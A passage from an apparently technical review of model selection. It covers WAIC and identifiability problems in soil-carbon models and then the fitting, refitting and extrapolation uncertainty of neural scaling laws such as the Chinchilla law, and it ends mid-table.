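The differences between the models were very large on Broadbalk. Davoudabadi and colleagues compared the models there by WAIC (lower is better), computed separately for three simulation chains. The last column of the table is a new calculation that divides the average WAIC by −2, to put it on the ELPD scale, and then by 984, the number of plots times the number of years.

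| Model | WAIC of the three chains, in thousands | Score per plot and year |
|---|---|---|
| Three pools, microbe-dependent decay | 173, 175, 176 | −89 |
| Five pools, microbe-dependent decay | 245, 252, 261 | −128 |
| Three pools, constant rates | 732, 733, 736 | −373 |
| Five pools, constant rates | 1,448, 1,466, 1,533 | −753 |

Davoudabadi and colleagues conclude that the three-pool model suits long records as well as short ones, and that microbe-dependent decay improves accuracy when data are plentiful. The gaps between models are much larger than the variation between chains, so rerunning the simulations would probably not change their ranking. But the values are so large that it is doubtful whether they measure accuracy.

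### What such large WAIC values imply

Davoudabadi and colleagues say that a WAIC value cannot be interpreted by itself and can exceed a million. That is true of a total, because it depends on the number of observations and the units. The score per observation is easier to interpret, because the models fix the size of the measurement errors in advance. At Tarlee, the three-pool model scored about −1.4 per field and year. At that rate, its WAIC on Broadbalk would be about 3,000. The best value in the table is about 60 times that, and the worst is about 500 times.

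The constant-rate model's poor fit alone can hardly explain the advantage of microbe-dependent decay. Microbe-dependent decay changes only the soil equations, not the crop equations, so nearly all of its advantage must come from soil measurements. For the three-pool model, the advantage is about 280,000 units on the ELPD scale. Even if researchers had measured soil carbon on every plot in every year, each measurement would have to account for 284 units. With a measurement error of 16%, the constant-rate model would have to miss by 24 standard deviations each time, getting the stock wrong by a factor of about 40. There are far fewer real measurements, so the errors would have to be larger still.

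A more likely source is WAIC's penalty, the effective number of parameters, which is the sum of the variances of each observation's log density. If the simulated stocks scatter around a measurement with a standard deviation r times the measurement error, the variance for that observation is r⁴/2, which is 0.5 when r is 1 but 312 when r is 5. Simulated stocks that typically differ from the measurement by a factor of two would be enough to produce a variance that large. The other part of WAIC, the fit, would be affected much less, because it averages the density before taking the log, and the simulations closest to the measurement dominate that average.

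The supplement supports this explanation, since its formula for the penalty takes the variance over the simulated stocks as well as the parameters. The explanation remains an inference because Davoudabadi and colleagues report only the totals. Reporting the fit and the penalty separately would show whether it is right. If it is, the constant-rate three-pool model has an effective number of parameters in the hundreds of thousands, although it has only about 4,000 hidden yearly values to estimate. An observation already reaches Vehtari and colleagues' reliability limit of 0.4 when r is just under 1.

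WAIC would then be ranking the models mainly by how widely their simulated histories scatter. The ranking would still mean that 164 years of data left the five-pool model's carbon stocks less well determined than the three-pool model's, which fits the five-pool model's vague forecasts at Brigalow. But it would not show that the five-pool model forecasts worse by tens of thousands of units.

Davoudabadi and colleagues also acknowledge that WAIC assumes observations are independent once the parameters are known, whereas a field's carbon stock this year depends on last year's. To address this, they describe scoring each year's observations given all the earlier ones, but they do not say whether the printed values were calculated this way. Even if they were, the parameters would be estimated from the whole record, so the score for 1900 would draw on data from 2000.

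The Broadbalk models may also leave out a large source of carbon. The printed equation for yearly inputs includes straw and roots but not manure, although one of the six plots has received manure throughout. The equation also adds all the straw to the soil every year, while the list of treatments mentions returned straw on only one plot, for 11 years. If the fits used the equation as printed, only random disturbances or slow decay could account for the carbon from manure. Microbe-dependent decay is almost always slower than decay at the constant rate K, so some of the microbe-dependent model's advantage could come from compensating for the missing manure.

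The comparison also changes two things at once. The older models reject or discard microbial carbon above the 5% limit, while the new ones return it to other pools. Broadbalk therefore gives some support to the three-pool model and very little to microbe-dependent decay itself.

### Equally good fits with different forecasts

More years of data may not help if the measurements cannot distinguish one set of parameter values from another. Suppose a field's carbon has held steady at 40 tonnes per hectare. Plants might add 2 tonnes a year while 5% of the stock decays, or add 4 tonnes while 10% decays. Both possibilities match every measurement of the total, but if the inputs stopped, the field would have about 24 tonnes left after ten years in the first case and 14 in the second.

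Environmental modellers use the term equifinality when many sets of parameter values fit the data about equally well, as they do here. It arises when parameters are not identifiable, which means that a change in one can compensate for a change in another. Thirty more years of steady totals would give a more precise estimate of the ratio of inputs to decay, but would not show which version is right. A single measurement of the carbon's age could, because the average age is about 20 years in the first version and 10 in the second.

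*Beyond behavioural models*, a March 2026 preprint by Van de Broek and Six, measures how much this matters in a modern soil model. The model tracks microbes, particulate matter (loose plant and microbial remains) and carbon attached to minerals. Van de Broek and Six could not reasonably estimate eight of its parameters in advance. They invented measurements for a typical soil with 48 tonnes of carbon per hectare in the top 20 cm, and took radiocarbon values from real forest soils.

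Van de Broek and Six calculated how a small change in each parameter would alter the "measured" quantities, to find out which parameters the data could determine. If two parameters alter those quantities in nearly the same proportions, a change in one can offset a change in the other. They summarised this in a collinearity index, γ. In a set of parameters with index γ, adjusting the others can offset a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the effect of changing one. They counted a set as identifiable if γ was below 10, which still allows up to 90% of the effect to be offset. Other studies have used limits from 5 to 20.

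Even with this fairly lenient limit, data on total carbon and nitrogen could identify only two of the eight parameters together. Adding separate measurements of the particulate and mineral-attached pools raised the number to three, and adding radiocarbon in each pool raised it to five. Radiocarbon helps because its level in the air rose sharply and then fell in the second half of the twentieth century, so the amount in a pool shows how fast its carbon is replaced. Van de Broek and Six cite earlier work by Sierra and colleagues, who found that data could identify at most four parameters together in simpler models with linear pools, the family to which RothC belongs.

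They then fitted the model in two ways, adjusting either all eight parameters or only the identifiable ones. Every version they kept reproduced the soil's total carbon to within one standard deviation. But when they fitted all eight parameters to total carbon alone, some versions had most of the carbon in the particulate pool and others had most of it attached to minerals. The model got the pool sizes right only when the data included them, and the pools' turnover right only when the data included radiocarbon.

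The versions diverged when Van de Broek and Six doubled the plant inputs for 100 years. When they fitted all eight parameters to the totals, soil carbon rose by 29% to 104%. When they fitted only identifiable parameters, it rose by 44% to 56%, whichever data they used. Once the data included radiocarbon, fitting all eight parameters gave similar forecasts to fitting five.

Fixing a parameter narrows a forecast whether or not the fixed value is correct, so the narrow range of 44% to 56% does not show that the forecast is accurate. Van de Broek and Six acknowledge that fixing a parameter hides uncertainty. They tested only the precision of the forecasts, because their data were invented and there were no real outcomes to compare the forecasts with. The tight priors on decay rates at Tarlee and Brigalow have much the same effect as fixing a parameter.

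All of these versions fit the existing totals about equally well, so a researcher could not use an information criterion, or cross-validation on more such totals, to determine which one will forecast correctly after the inputs change. To tell them apart, the researcher needs a measurement that they predict differently. This can be a new kind of measurement, such as radiocarbon, or total carbon measured after someone has changed what goes into the soil. A longer series of the same measurement helps only if it includes an event for which the versions predict different responses.

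This is probably a large part of the five-pool model's difficulty. The prior for each of its eight transfer shares is uniform from 0 to 1. A measurement of total carbon constrains only the sum of the pools, and the humus and particulate measurements that could separate them have large assumed errors. Scarce data added to the difficulty at Tarlee and Brigalow, but even with another century of crop yields and occasional carbon totals, changes in many of the same shares could still offset one another.

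### Validation and ensembles

The usual safeguard is validation, which means comparing a model's predictions with measurements that were not used to fit it. Garsia, Moinet and colleagues (2023), in *The challenge of selecting an appropriate soil organic carbon simulation model*, searched for validations of 221 soil-carbon models. For 157 of them (71%), they found none that met their modest criteria. A validation had to use direct measurements, separate from those used to calibrate or start the model, and the researchers who ran it had to report a measure of fit that they considered successful.

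About a third of the 64 validated models had passed only one test, in one country and on one type of land. RothC had been tested by far the most, in 25 studies covering 22 countries. According to Garsia and colleagues' list, 17 of the 64 had been compared only with carbon stocks at a single date. Equifinality makes that a weak test of a forecasting model, since every version in Van de Broek and Six's experiment would pass it even though their forecasts differed.

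Calibrating a model on a field's own past measurements can improve forecasts over periods shorter than a decade. Over longer periods, neither RothC nor statistical models trained on site data have been consistently reliable.

Some soil scientists have responded by running several models side by side instead of choosing one. *me4soc* (Bruni, Lehtonen and colleagues, July 2026) presents a web application that does this for forest soils. The application runs five models of carbon stocks, including RothC, and a sixth model for greenhouse gases. In an example from a spruce forest in France, the average carbon stock across the models fell by 2% over ten years. The results of individual models ranged from a gain of 9% to a loss of 22%, although Bruni and colleagues had standardised the input data and scaled every model to the same starting stock.

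Someone who used only one of the five models would not have seen this disagreement. But the range across the models is not a confidence interval, and the truth may lie outside it. Two of the models share the same structure, and all five assume that each pool loses carbon in proportion to its size. Van de Broek and Six showed how much such assumptions can matter by comparing four formulations of a simpler model. When they fitted only the identifiable parameters, doubling the inputs raised soil carbon by roughly 60% to 70% in two formulations and by 100% in the other two.

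The application gives every model equal weight, and Bruni and colleagues call it a simulation platform rather than a calibrated predictive system. They suggest that future versions could weight the models by how well they predict observations, which would require repeated measurements over time. More complex models would need more measurements because they have more parameters to calibrate.

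## Equally good fits of one scaling law that disagree at larger scale

Equifinality is also a problem for scaling laws when researchers extrapolate, although scaling laws look much less prone to it than the soil models. The best-known scaling law has only five parameters, and researchers sometimes fit it to more than a hundred training runs.

### The Chinchilla law

A laboratory with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They summarised the final losses in a formula:

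L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. The law's own five parameters are the ones an analyst has to estimate:

- E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large N and D became. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make errors. In theory, E is the entropy of natural text.
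- A and α describe the loss that comes from the model's limited size. With α at 0.34, doubling N cuts this part of the loss by 21%.
- B and β describe the loss that comes from limited training, in the same way.

Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so the formula implies a best N and D for any compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same training compute. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law.

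### Fitting and refitting the law

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law by comparing the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses, so a 1% error counts the same at any level of loss. They scored each error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the error up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. They set the threshold at 0.001, an error of about 0.1%, so that a few odd runs could not dominate the fit. With a larger threshold, the law fitted the small runs too closely and predicted held-out larger runs poorly.

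No direct calculation gives the best parameter values, so an optimiser has to start from a guess and improve it step by step. It may stop at values that fit better than any nearby but are not the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result.

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they read the losses of 245 runs from the colours of the points in a published figure. They excluded five outliers and refitted the law to the rest.

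| Parameter | Original estimate | Refitted estimate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original paper had rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. But even the unrounded values fitted worse than the new ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had minimised the average Huber loss over the runs instead of the sum, which made the loss values so small that the optimiser stopped too early.

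The early stop also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. The original interval for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute was 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs. The original estimates also implied that the best training run would use about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used 20, which is close to what the refitted law implies.

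An optimiser that stops early can also distort an information criterion, which should be calculated at each formula's best fit. Besiroglu and colleagues turned the Huber loss into a likelihood by defining a probability distribution whose negative logarithm is the Huber loss plus a constant. On the reconstructed data, the original unrounded parameter values had a log likelihood 42 units below that of the refit. An analyst who scored the law with those values would get an AIC 84 units too high, which equals the penalty for 42 extra parameters.

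### How irreducible loss and an exponent trade off

For a medium-sized run, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the original and refitted values both predict a loss of about 2.53. The original values divide this into 1.69 for E, 0.36 for limited size and 0.48 for limited data, while the refitted values divide it into 1.82, 0.36 and 0.36. The refit shifts part of the data term into E, and its higher β makes the rest of that term shrink faster as the amount of data grows.

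With 240 runs, the data can tell these two sets of values apart. With fewer or noisier runs, they might not. A simpler law with one variable shows why. Let x be training compute, measured in multiples of the smallest run, and suppose that the largest run has x = 100. The table compares two curves:

- L = 1.8 + 1.2/x^0.18
- L = 1.6 + 1.393/x^0.1442

| Compute (x) | Loss with E = 1.8 | Loss with E = 1.6 |
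|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.993 |
| 10 | 2.593 | 2.599 |
| 100 (largest run) | 2.324 | 2.317 |
| 30,000 (300 times the largest run) | 1.988 | 1.915 |
| Unlimited | 1.800 | 1.600 |

Within the range of the data, the curves never differ by more than about 0.007 in loss, which is less than the 0.01 or so to which Besiroglu and colleagues could read a loss from the published figure. Suppose an analyst has twelve runs, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over this range, with a random error of 1% in each. If one of the curves is true, the runs will favour it by an average of only 0.2 units of log likelihood, or odds of about 1.2 to 1. More precise measurements would help a great deal, since errors of 0.1% would raise the average lead to about 22 units.

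At 300 times the largest run, the curves differ by only 0.07 in loss, but a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the loss above E takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is 47 times on the first curve and 122 times on the second. The second curve reaches a loss of 1.915 at x = 30,000, while the first reaches it only at x = 455,000, or 15 times as much compute. The second reaches 1.8 at about x = 700,000, but the first never reaches 1.8 at any amount of compute.

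Fits to real models show the same dependence. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving E out of a fit to six Pythia models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The fit without E was also much worse, which is good evidence against E = 0, but zero is the easiest value to reject. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that its data did not uniquely determine the exponent of a single power law. The exponent changed with the level where the loss was assumed to flatten out.

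In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the data determine E only weakly and that the other coefficients shift to compensate. When they removed E from the quantity the optimiser minimises, the Chinchilla law's error on the most distant runs in one collection fell from 2.46% to 0.79%, but its error when only the amount of data went beyond the fitted range rose from 1.98% to 2.61%.

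### Fits at least as good as the standard one

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the disagreement on four published sets of training runs: the Chinchilla set, again read from a figure, and sets from Meta's Llama 3, Apple and an open project called Delphi. Each set has 81 to 149 runs. In the Delphi set, the largest run used about 110 times as much compute as the smallest, and in Apple's the ratio was about 36,000.

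Mlodozeniec and Frei first fitted the five-parameter law in the standard way, from 3,125 starting points. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well. From these they kept the two curves with the highest and lowest predicted loss at 300 times the largest training compute, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set of runs. They call this a Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for cases in which very different models fit the data about equally well.

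The range was this wide partly because the data are ambiguous and partly because the standard fits were poor, which let many other curves match them. The standard fits had a loss between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. More starting points usually brought a fit closer to the minimum, but on the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points gave a better fit than 3,125. Mlodozeniec and Frei averaged the Huber loss over the runs and left the optimiser at its default settings. Early stopping, which also affected the original Chinchilla fit, may therefore explain some of the excess loss.

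The significance of a 2% or 180% increase in fitting loss depends on the number of runs. If most errors are larger than the Huber threshold, raising the loss by a fraction p raises −2 ln L by about 2n ln(1 + p), where n is the number of runs. A conventional 95% interval for a prediction includes every fit whose −2 ln L is within 3.84 of the best fit's. This allows a loss up to about 2.4% above the minimum with 81 independent runs, or 1.3% with 149. The range of equally good curves is therefore comparable to ordinary statistical uncertainty where the standard fit was 2% above the minimum, but includes many curves that fit too poorly to meet this criterion where it was 180% above.

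The figure of 14 to 146 times therefore probably overstates how ambiguous the data are in at least one of the sets. However, Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme curves with a local search, which may have missed more extreme ones and so made the figure too low.

The same calculation shows how a poor fit could mislead someone comparing formulas. With this many runs, a fit 2% above the minimum has an AIC 3 to 6 units too high, and for a fit 180% above, the error is roughly 170 to 310 units. AIC adds only 2 units for an extra parameter, so one formula could score better than another just because the optimiser got closer to its minimum.

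Readers often cannot check a published scaling law for this problem. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many left out details needed to replicate their conclusions. Papers also differ in their formula, training set-up and fitting method, and these choices can change the conclusions significantly.

### Searching every possible fit

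Trying more starting points can improve a fit but cannot prove that it is the best. Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound, a method that can provide this proof. It divides the space of parameter values into boxes and discards each box that cannot contain the best fit.

The method needs a quick way to find the best fit that a box could possibly contain. For this, Mlodozeniec and Frei rewrote the law. With one variable, it becomes

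L = E + C r^s

where C is the loss above E at the smallest run, r is e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of a run's compute divided by that of the smallest run. Since s is never negative in the data, raising E, C or r never lowers the prediction for any run. The search then goes as follows:

1. Take a box, meaning a range of values for each parameter. The lowest values in the box give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
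2. Compare each observed loss with this range of predictions. If the loss lies inside, some curve in the box might match that run exactly. If it lies outside, its distance from the range is the least error that any curve in the box can make.
3. Average the Huber losses of these unavoidable errors. No curve in the box can fit better than this bound.
4. Discard the box if its bound is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut it in half along its longest side and repeat, always taking the box with the lowest bound next.
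5. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

In the numerical example, one possible box has E from 1.9 to 2.1, C from 1.2 to 1.4 and α from 0.14 to 0.18. The lowest prediction from any curve in this box for the run at x = 100 is 2.42. If the observed loss is 2.32, every curve in the box is at least 4.4% too high for that run. A few such errors are enough to rule out the whole box without testing any curve in it.

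With a small change, the search for the best fit can instead find the highest forecast among all good fits. The computer first finds the minimum fitting loss and sets a tolerance, such as 1% above it. It then repeatedly splits the box with the highest prediction at the target scale, discarding any box in which every curve fits worse than the tolerance. When every curve in the box with the highest prediction fits within the tolerance, plus a small margin, that prediction is the upper edge of the forecast.

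Searching instead for the lowest value gives the lower edge, and repeating both searches at many scales gives a band that Mlodozeniec and Frei call a prediction envelope. Within the parameter ranges searched, every curve that meets the tolerance lies inside the envelope at those scales.

The worst-case time needed to obtain the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a three-parameter law, each edge took under a minute. For the five-parameter law, Mlodozeniec and Frei could bound the minimum fitting loss, which showed that the standard fits were 2% to 180% above it. But they lacked the computing power to certify narrow-tolerance envelopes for the four real sets, so they relied on a local search there.

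### A certified example, and a band that misses the truth

Mlodozeniec and Frei certified an envelope for invented data, using ten runs over a 10,000-fold range of compute with 2% noise. They fitted the three-parameter law to these runs. Two of the fits had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other and within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

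This is the clearest evidence that better optimisation does not remove the ambiguity. A difference of 0.12% over ten runs changes AIC by about 0.02. The 1% tolerance is strict for so few runs, since a conventional 95% interval would include fits up to about 21% above the minimum. The example does not show how common such cases are, because Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the data so that several curves would fit well.

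The true curve behind these data has a bend that the fitted formula cannot reproduce. The curve's exponent is 0.47 for small runs and 0.33 for larger ones, and its loss has no floor. At 300 times the largest run, all the fits within 1% of the minimum predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24. The true curve's equation gives 0.045, less than half the lower edge of this envelope. The envelope therefore shows how much the good fits of one formula disagree, but it is not a confidence interval for the true loss, because if the formula is wrong, all of its good fits can be wrong in the same direction.

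### Repeating the experiment

An envelope is calculated from one fixed set of measured losses. A laboratory that repeated its training runs would get slightly different losses, and so a different best fit. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this sampling error by comparing independent estimates of the Chinchilla law, each based on 128 runs of language models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The estimates agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because their values for E varied greatly.

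If E were known, the extrapolation would be much safer. The logarithm of the loss above E would follow a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and Lourie and colleagues give a formula for how errors spread along such a line. When size and data grow together, 300 times as much compute means a model about 17 times as large. A 1% error in the loss above E at the largest of four equally spaced sizes would grow to only about 1.9% at that larger size. But the analyst must also estimate E, and Lourie and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable until the loss has begun to level off, which it had not in models this small.

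This uncertainty can reverse a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, one with a normalisation step before each main block of the network and one with it after. They fitted a law to each design at 4 and 34 million parameters and tested it at 134 million. When each design had its own E, normalising after the block appeared to become better at sizes beyond any they had trained, but when the two designs shared one E, normalising before it stayed better.

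Both versions predicted the 134-million-parameter runs about equally well, so a test at four times the fitted size could not show which assumption was better. Lourie and colleagues preferred normalisation beforehand because it performed better in the range they had measured and was easier to tune. Their choice is reasonable and does not depend on extrapolating the loss.

Some uses of the law depend less on E. The formula for the best N and D at a given budget does not include E, so an error in E matters only through the exponents and coefficients that shift with it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the advice on balancing model size and data held up under various changes to the analysis. That advice can still be imprecise, since for budgets of 10^26 operations or more, the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues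 is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Why selection methods cannot pick among these fits

All the curves compared here are versions of one formula, with the same number of parameters fitted to the same runs. AIC, AICc and BIC therefore give each curve the same penalty, and their scores differ only because some curves fit the runs better than others. In the invented example, the scores differ by about 0.02 for curves whose predictions differ 74.6-fold. An analyst who looks only at the best fit's score would miss the other curves that fit almost as well.

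Cross-validation does not choose among them either. The analyst refits the law at each step, so the score evaluates the formula and the fitting procedure rather than one set of parameter values. It can still help to choose the procedure, as when Hoffmann and colleagues used held-out larger runs to set the Huber threshold. A Bayesian analyst can avoid choosing by averaging over all the plausible parameter values. The forecast then widens as the curves diverge, which shows uncertainty that a single line would leave out.

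To tell the curves apart, the analyst needs a run at a scale where their predictions differ. In the numerical example, one more run at ten times the largest scale, with the same 1% error, would provide about five times as much evidence as the original twelve runs combined. The Delphi project trained seven larger models for this kind of check, the largest with nearly 300 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit.

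## Choosing between formulas for the scaling of loss

Selection methods can barely separate near-equal fits of one scaling law, but they give different scores to different formulas. A laboratory needs to know whether the formula that scores best on its existing runs will also best predict its larger runs. Several studies from 2026 score the same formulas on both existing and larger runs. The two scores usually agree when one formula is far ahead, but when the leading formulas are close, the score on existing runs only weakly indicates which will best predict larger runs.

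### The candidates

Some formulas have a single variable X, which can be the number of a model's parameters or the amount of its training data:

- Power law: L = (X₀/X)^α
- Power law with a floor: L = E + (X₀/X)^α
- Smoothly broken power law: L = (X_c/X)^α₂ × (1 + X_c/X)^(α₁ − α₂)

On a graph with logarithmic scales, the first formula gives a straight line and the second gives a curve that flattens out. The third bends from one straight line to another around X_c. Its exponent is α₁ well below X_c and α₂ well above it.

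Formulas for model size N and data D together differ in how they combine the two:

- Additive (Chinchilla): L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
- Coupled (Kaplan, 2020): L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D
- Coupled with a floor (Skaling): L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ

In the additive law, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model, but in a coupled law the amount depends on the model's size. For example, if κ = 0.4 and the size and data terms both equal 1, halving the data term lowers the loss above E from 1.32 to 1.18. For a much larger model, with a size term of 0.1, the same change lowers it from 1.04 to 0.82. When κ is below 1, extra data helps a large model more than a small one. When κ = 1, the Skaling law becomes the Chinchilla law.

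### Information criteria on seven losses

The smallest data set comes from *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (Großmann, Grunert and Runge, 2026). They trained three neural networks, which differ in how they represent the atoms' surroundings, to predict how metals respond to light. The training sets doubled in size from 2,500 to 160,000 calculated materials, which gave seven losses per network, each averaged over three training runs. They then chose among four formulas by AICc (lower is better).

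| Formula | Parameters | Two-body network, first version | Two-body network, second version | Three-body network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2 | −36.2 | −34.9 | −39.9 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | −29.2 | −27.9 | −32.9 |
| Broken power law | 3 | −57.7 | −44.9 | −57.7 |
| Broken power law with free amplitude | 4 | −49.9 | −38.7 | −48.5 |

Adding a floor to the power law did not improve the fit. For every network, the score is exactly 7 units worse than the plain power law's, which is the AICc penalty for a third parameter when n = 7. The broken law scores 10 to 22 units better than the plain power law. For the first network, the broken law's typical error is about 0.006 in loss, compared with 0.046 for the power law.

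The parameter counts leave out the variance of the errors, which matters a lot with only seven points. Including it reduces the broken law's leads over the power law to 14.5, 3.0 and 10.8 units. The broken law still scores best for every network, but the evidence is modest for the second one.

The penalty also favoured the three-parameter broken law over the four-parameter one. Making the amplitude a fourth free parameter cut the squared error by between a half and two-thirds, but it raised the penalty by 14 units, which outweighed the better fit. The three-parameter law's good score depends partly on the units of the loss, however, because the law fixes the loss at the break at 2^(α₁ − α₂), or about 0.83 for the first network. If all the losses were multiplied by ten, the plain power law would fit as well as before with a new X₀, but the three-parameter broken law generally would not.

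Großmann and colleagues put the break at about 27,000 to 52,000 materials, inside the measured range. The exponent rises from 0.15–0.18 below the break to 0.38–0.42 above it, so the same proportional increase in data reduces the loss more above the break. The study has no held-out test, but its fitted curve shows how a forecast from less data would have done. For the first network, a power law through the four smallest training sets would predict a loss of about 0.73 at 160,000 materials, while the fitted broken law gives 0.58. With only those four points, AICc is undefined for the broken law, which has three parameters. With five points, the broken law would need a squared error 98% lower than the power law's to get a better AICc.

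For the number of model parameters, again with seven losses per network, a power law with a floor scored best for two of the three networks. A broken power law scored 1.4 units better for the third, but Großmann and colleagues used the power law with a floor for all three to keep them comparable. A gap of 1.4 units is too small to justify a different choice. Still, as the number of parameters grows, the loss levels off under a power law with a floor but keeps falling under a broken power law.

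In experiments that varied data and model size together, the coupled formula had a lower (better) AICc than the additive one, by 91 for one network and 74 for the other. Both formulas had five parameters, so the difference comes entirely from how well they fit the data.

### Information criteria on seventy-six losses

With more runs, the criteria can reject poor formulas decisively but may still leave several good ones nearly tied. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, trained language models of 51, 124 and 253 million parameters with four training algorithms. They used 1 to 256 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, going beyond 32 times only for the smallest model, and obtained 76 losses.

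They compared seven formulas. All had one floor E for the four algorithms and separate values for most other constants, which is why the parameter counts are high. Two of the formulas are additive in model size and an overtraining factor f = D/(20N):

L = E + A/N^α + C/(N^u f^δ)

Everett and Qiu also left out groups of runs, refitted the five better formulas and measured their errors on the missing runs. The errors below are in thousandths of a unit of loss. For the fifth column, they left out the longest run of every model and algorithm at once. For the last column, they left out each model size in turn.

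| Formula | Parameters | AICc | BIC | Error on longest runs | Error on a missing model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, shared size exponent | 18 | −822.8 | −792.8 | 7.0 | 59 |
| Additive in N and f, shared size exponent | 18 | −821.8 | −791.9 | 6.9 | 36 |
| Coupled, shared inner exponent | 18 | −821.0 | −791.0 | 7.3 | 60 |
| Coupled, separate size exponents | 21 | −819.9 | −788.1 | 7.7 | 184 |
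| Additive in N and f, separate size exponents | 21 | −818.2 | −786.4 | 7.7 | 14 |
| Chinchilla | 17 | −600.5 | −571.5 | – | – |
| Interaction term | 21 | −580.8 | −548.9 | – | – |

The Chinchilla law's AICc is 222 units higher than that of the best formula. It predicts too high a loss at both ends of the range and too low a loss in the middle. No reasonable change to the penalty for extra parameters would make up the difference in AICc.

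The top two formulas are less than 1 unit apart on both criteria. They are also nearly tied on the longest runs, so choosing by AICc did no harm there. However, leaving out the longest run of each size only tests how well the formulas predict loss at twice as much training as the longest run still in the fit. Everett and Qiu chose the coupled formula with a shared size exponent, but they say this is not evidence that it is uniquely correct. When they resampled the data, the ranking of the formulas changed.

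AICc was no guide to how well a formula would predict the loss for a model size left out of the fit. The formula it ranked fifth had an error of 14, about a quarter of the 59 for the formula it ranked first. The top-ranked formula had an error of 62 even for the middle size, which required only interpolation.

Leaving out one size leaves only two, which is too few to determine how loss depends on size. In the additive formula with separate size exponents, each algorithm has its own A and α, which can match the levels at two sizes for a range of values of E. The floor, E, therefore can't be identified, and the small error of 14 must be partly due to where the optimiser happened to stop. The coupled formula with separate size exponents is similarly flexible, and its error of 184 was the largest of the five. This is another case of equifinality. Everett and Qiu responded by sharing the exponent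 among the algorithms, which narrows the possibilities but doesn't show that the algorithms have the same exponent.

The bottom row of the table shows that a formula's score can depend on how it is fitted. The interaction formula has a data term C/(N^γ D^δ). Substituting D/(20N) for f turns the additive formula with separate size exponents into the interaction formula, with γ = u − δ, yet the two scores differ by 237 units. Everett and Qiu required γ to be positive in the interaction formula, which rules out a data term that grows with model size. Such growth is plausible, since a larger model may need more text to be equally well trained.

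This restriction cannot fully explain why the interaction formula fits slightly worse than the Chinchilla law. The Chinchilla law is the limiting case of the interaction formula as γ approaches zero, so the interaction formula should fit at least about as well. The search therefore either stopped too early or excluded values near zero.

### Scores on larger runs

An analyst can avoid relying on a penalty by fitting the formulas without the largest runs and then scoring them on those runs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) does this for nine sets of runs. It also reports the same formulas' errors on the fitted runs and in random five-fold cross-validation, where each fifth of the runs is left out in turn.

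Their own formula has eight fitted parameters and distinguishes the number of unique examples, D, from the total number seen in training, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss can never exceed it. The last term in h represents over-fitting by a large network trained on few examples. The five older formulas were:

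- the Chinchilla law
- a repetition law by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeated data gradually lose their value
- M4, a one-variable formula with a floor and a ceiling
- a power law with two breaks in a single combined variable
- the Farseer law, which has nine parameters and a data exponent that changes with model size

Bryant and Liu's formula had the lowest error on the fitted runs in all nine sets. Each set had two extrapolation tests, one on the runs with the most compute and one on those with the most data. The same formula had the lowest error in 16 of these 18 tests, so choosing by error on the fitted runs would have picked the best formula in 16. Choosing by five-fold cross-validation would have picked it in 12, counting one tie as agreement. The two tests gave identical figures for one set, so there are only 17 separate tests.

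That agreement comes mostly from one formula being better than the rest. A harder test is to compare only the five older formulas. The table below shows which of them had the lowest error on each set.

| Set of runs | Fitted runs | Five-fold | Most compute | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Repetition | Repetition | M4 | Chinchilla |
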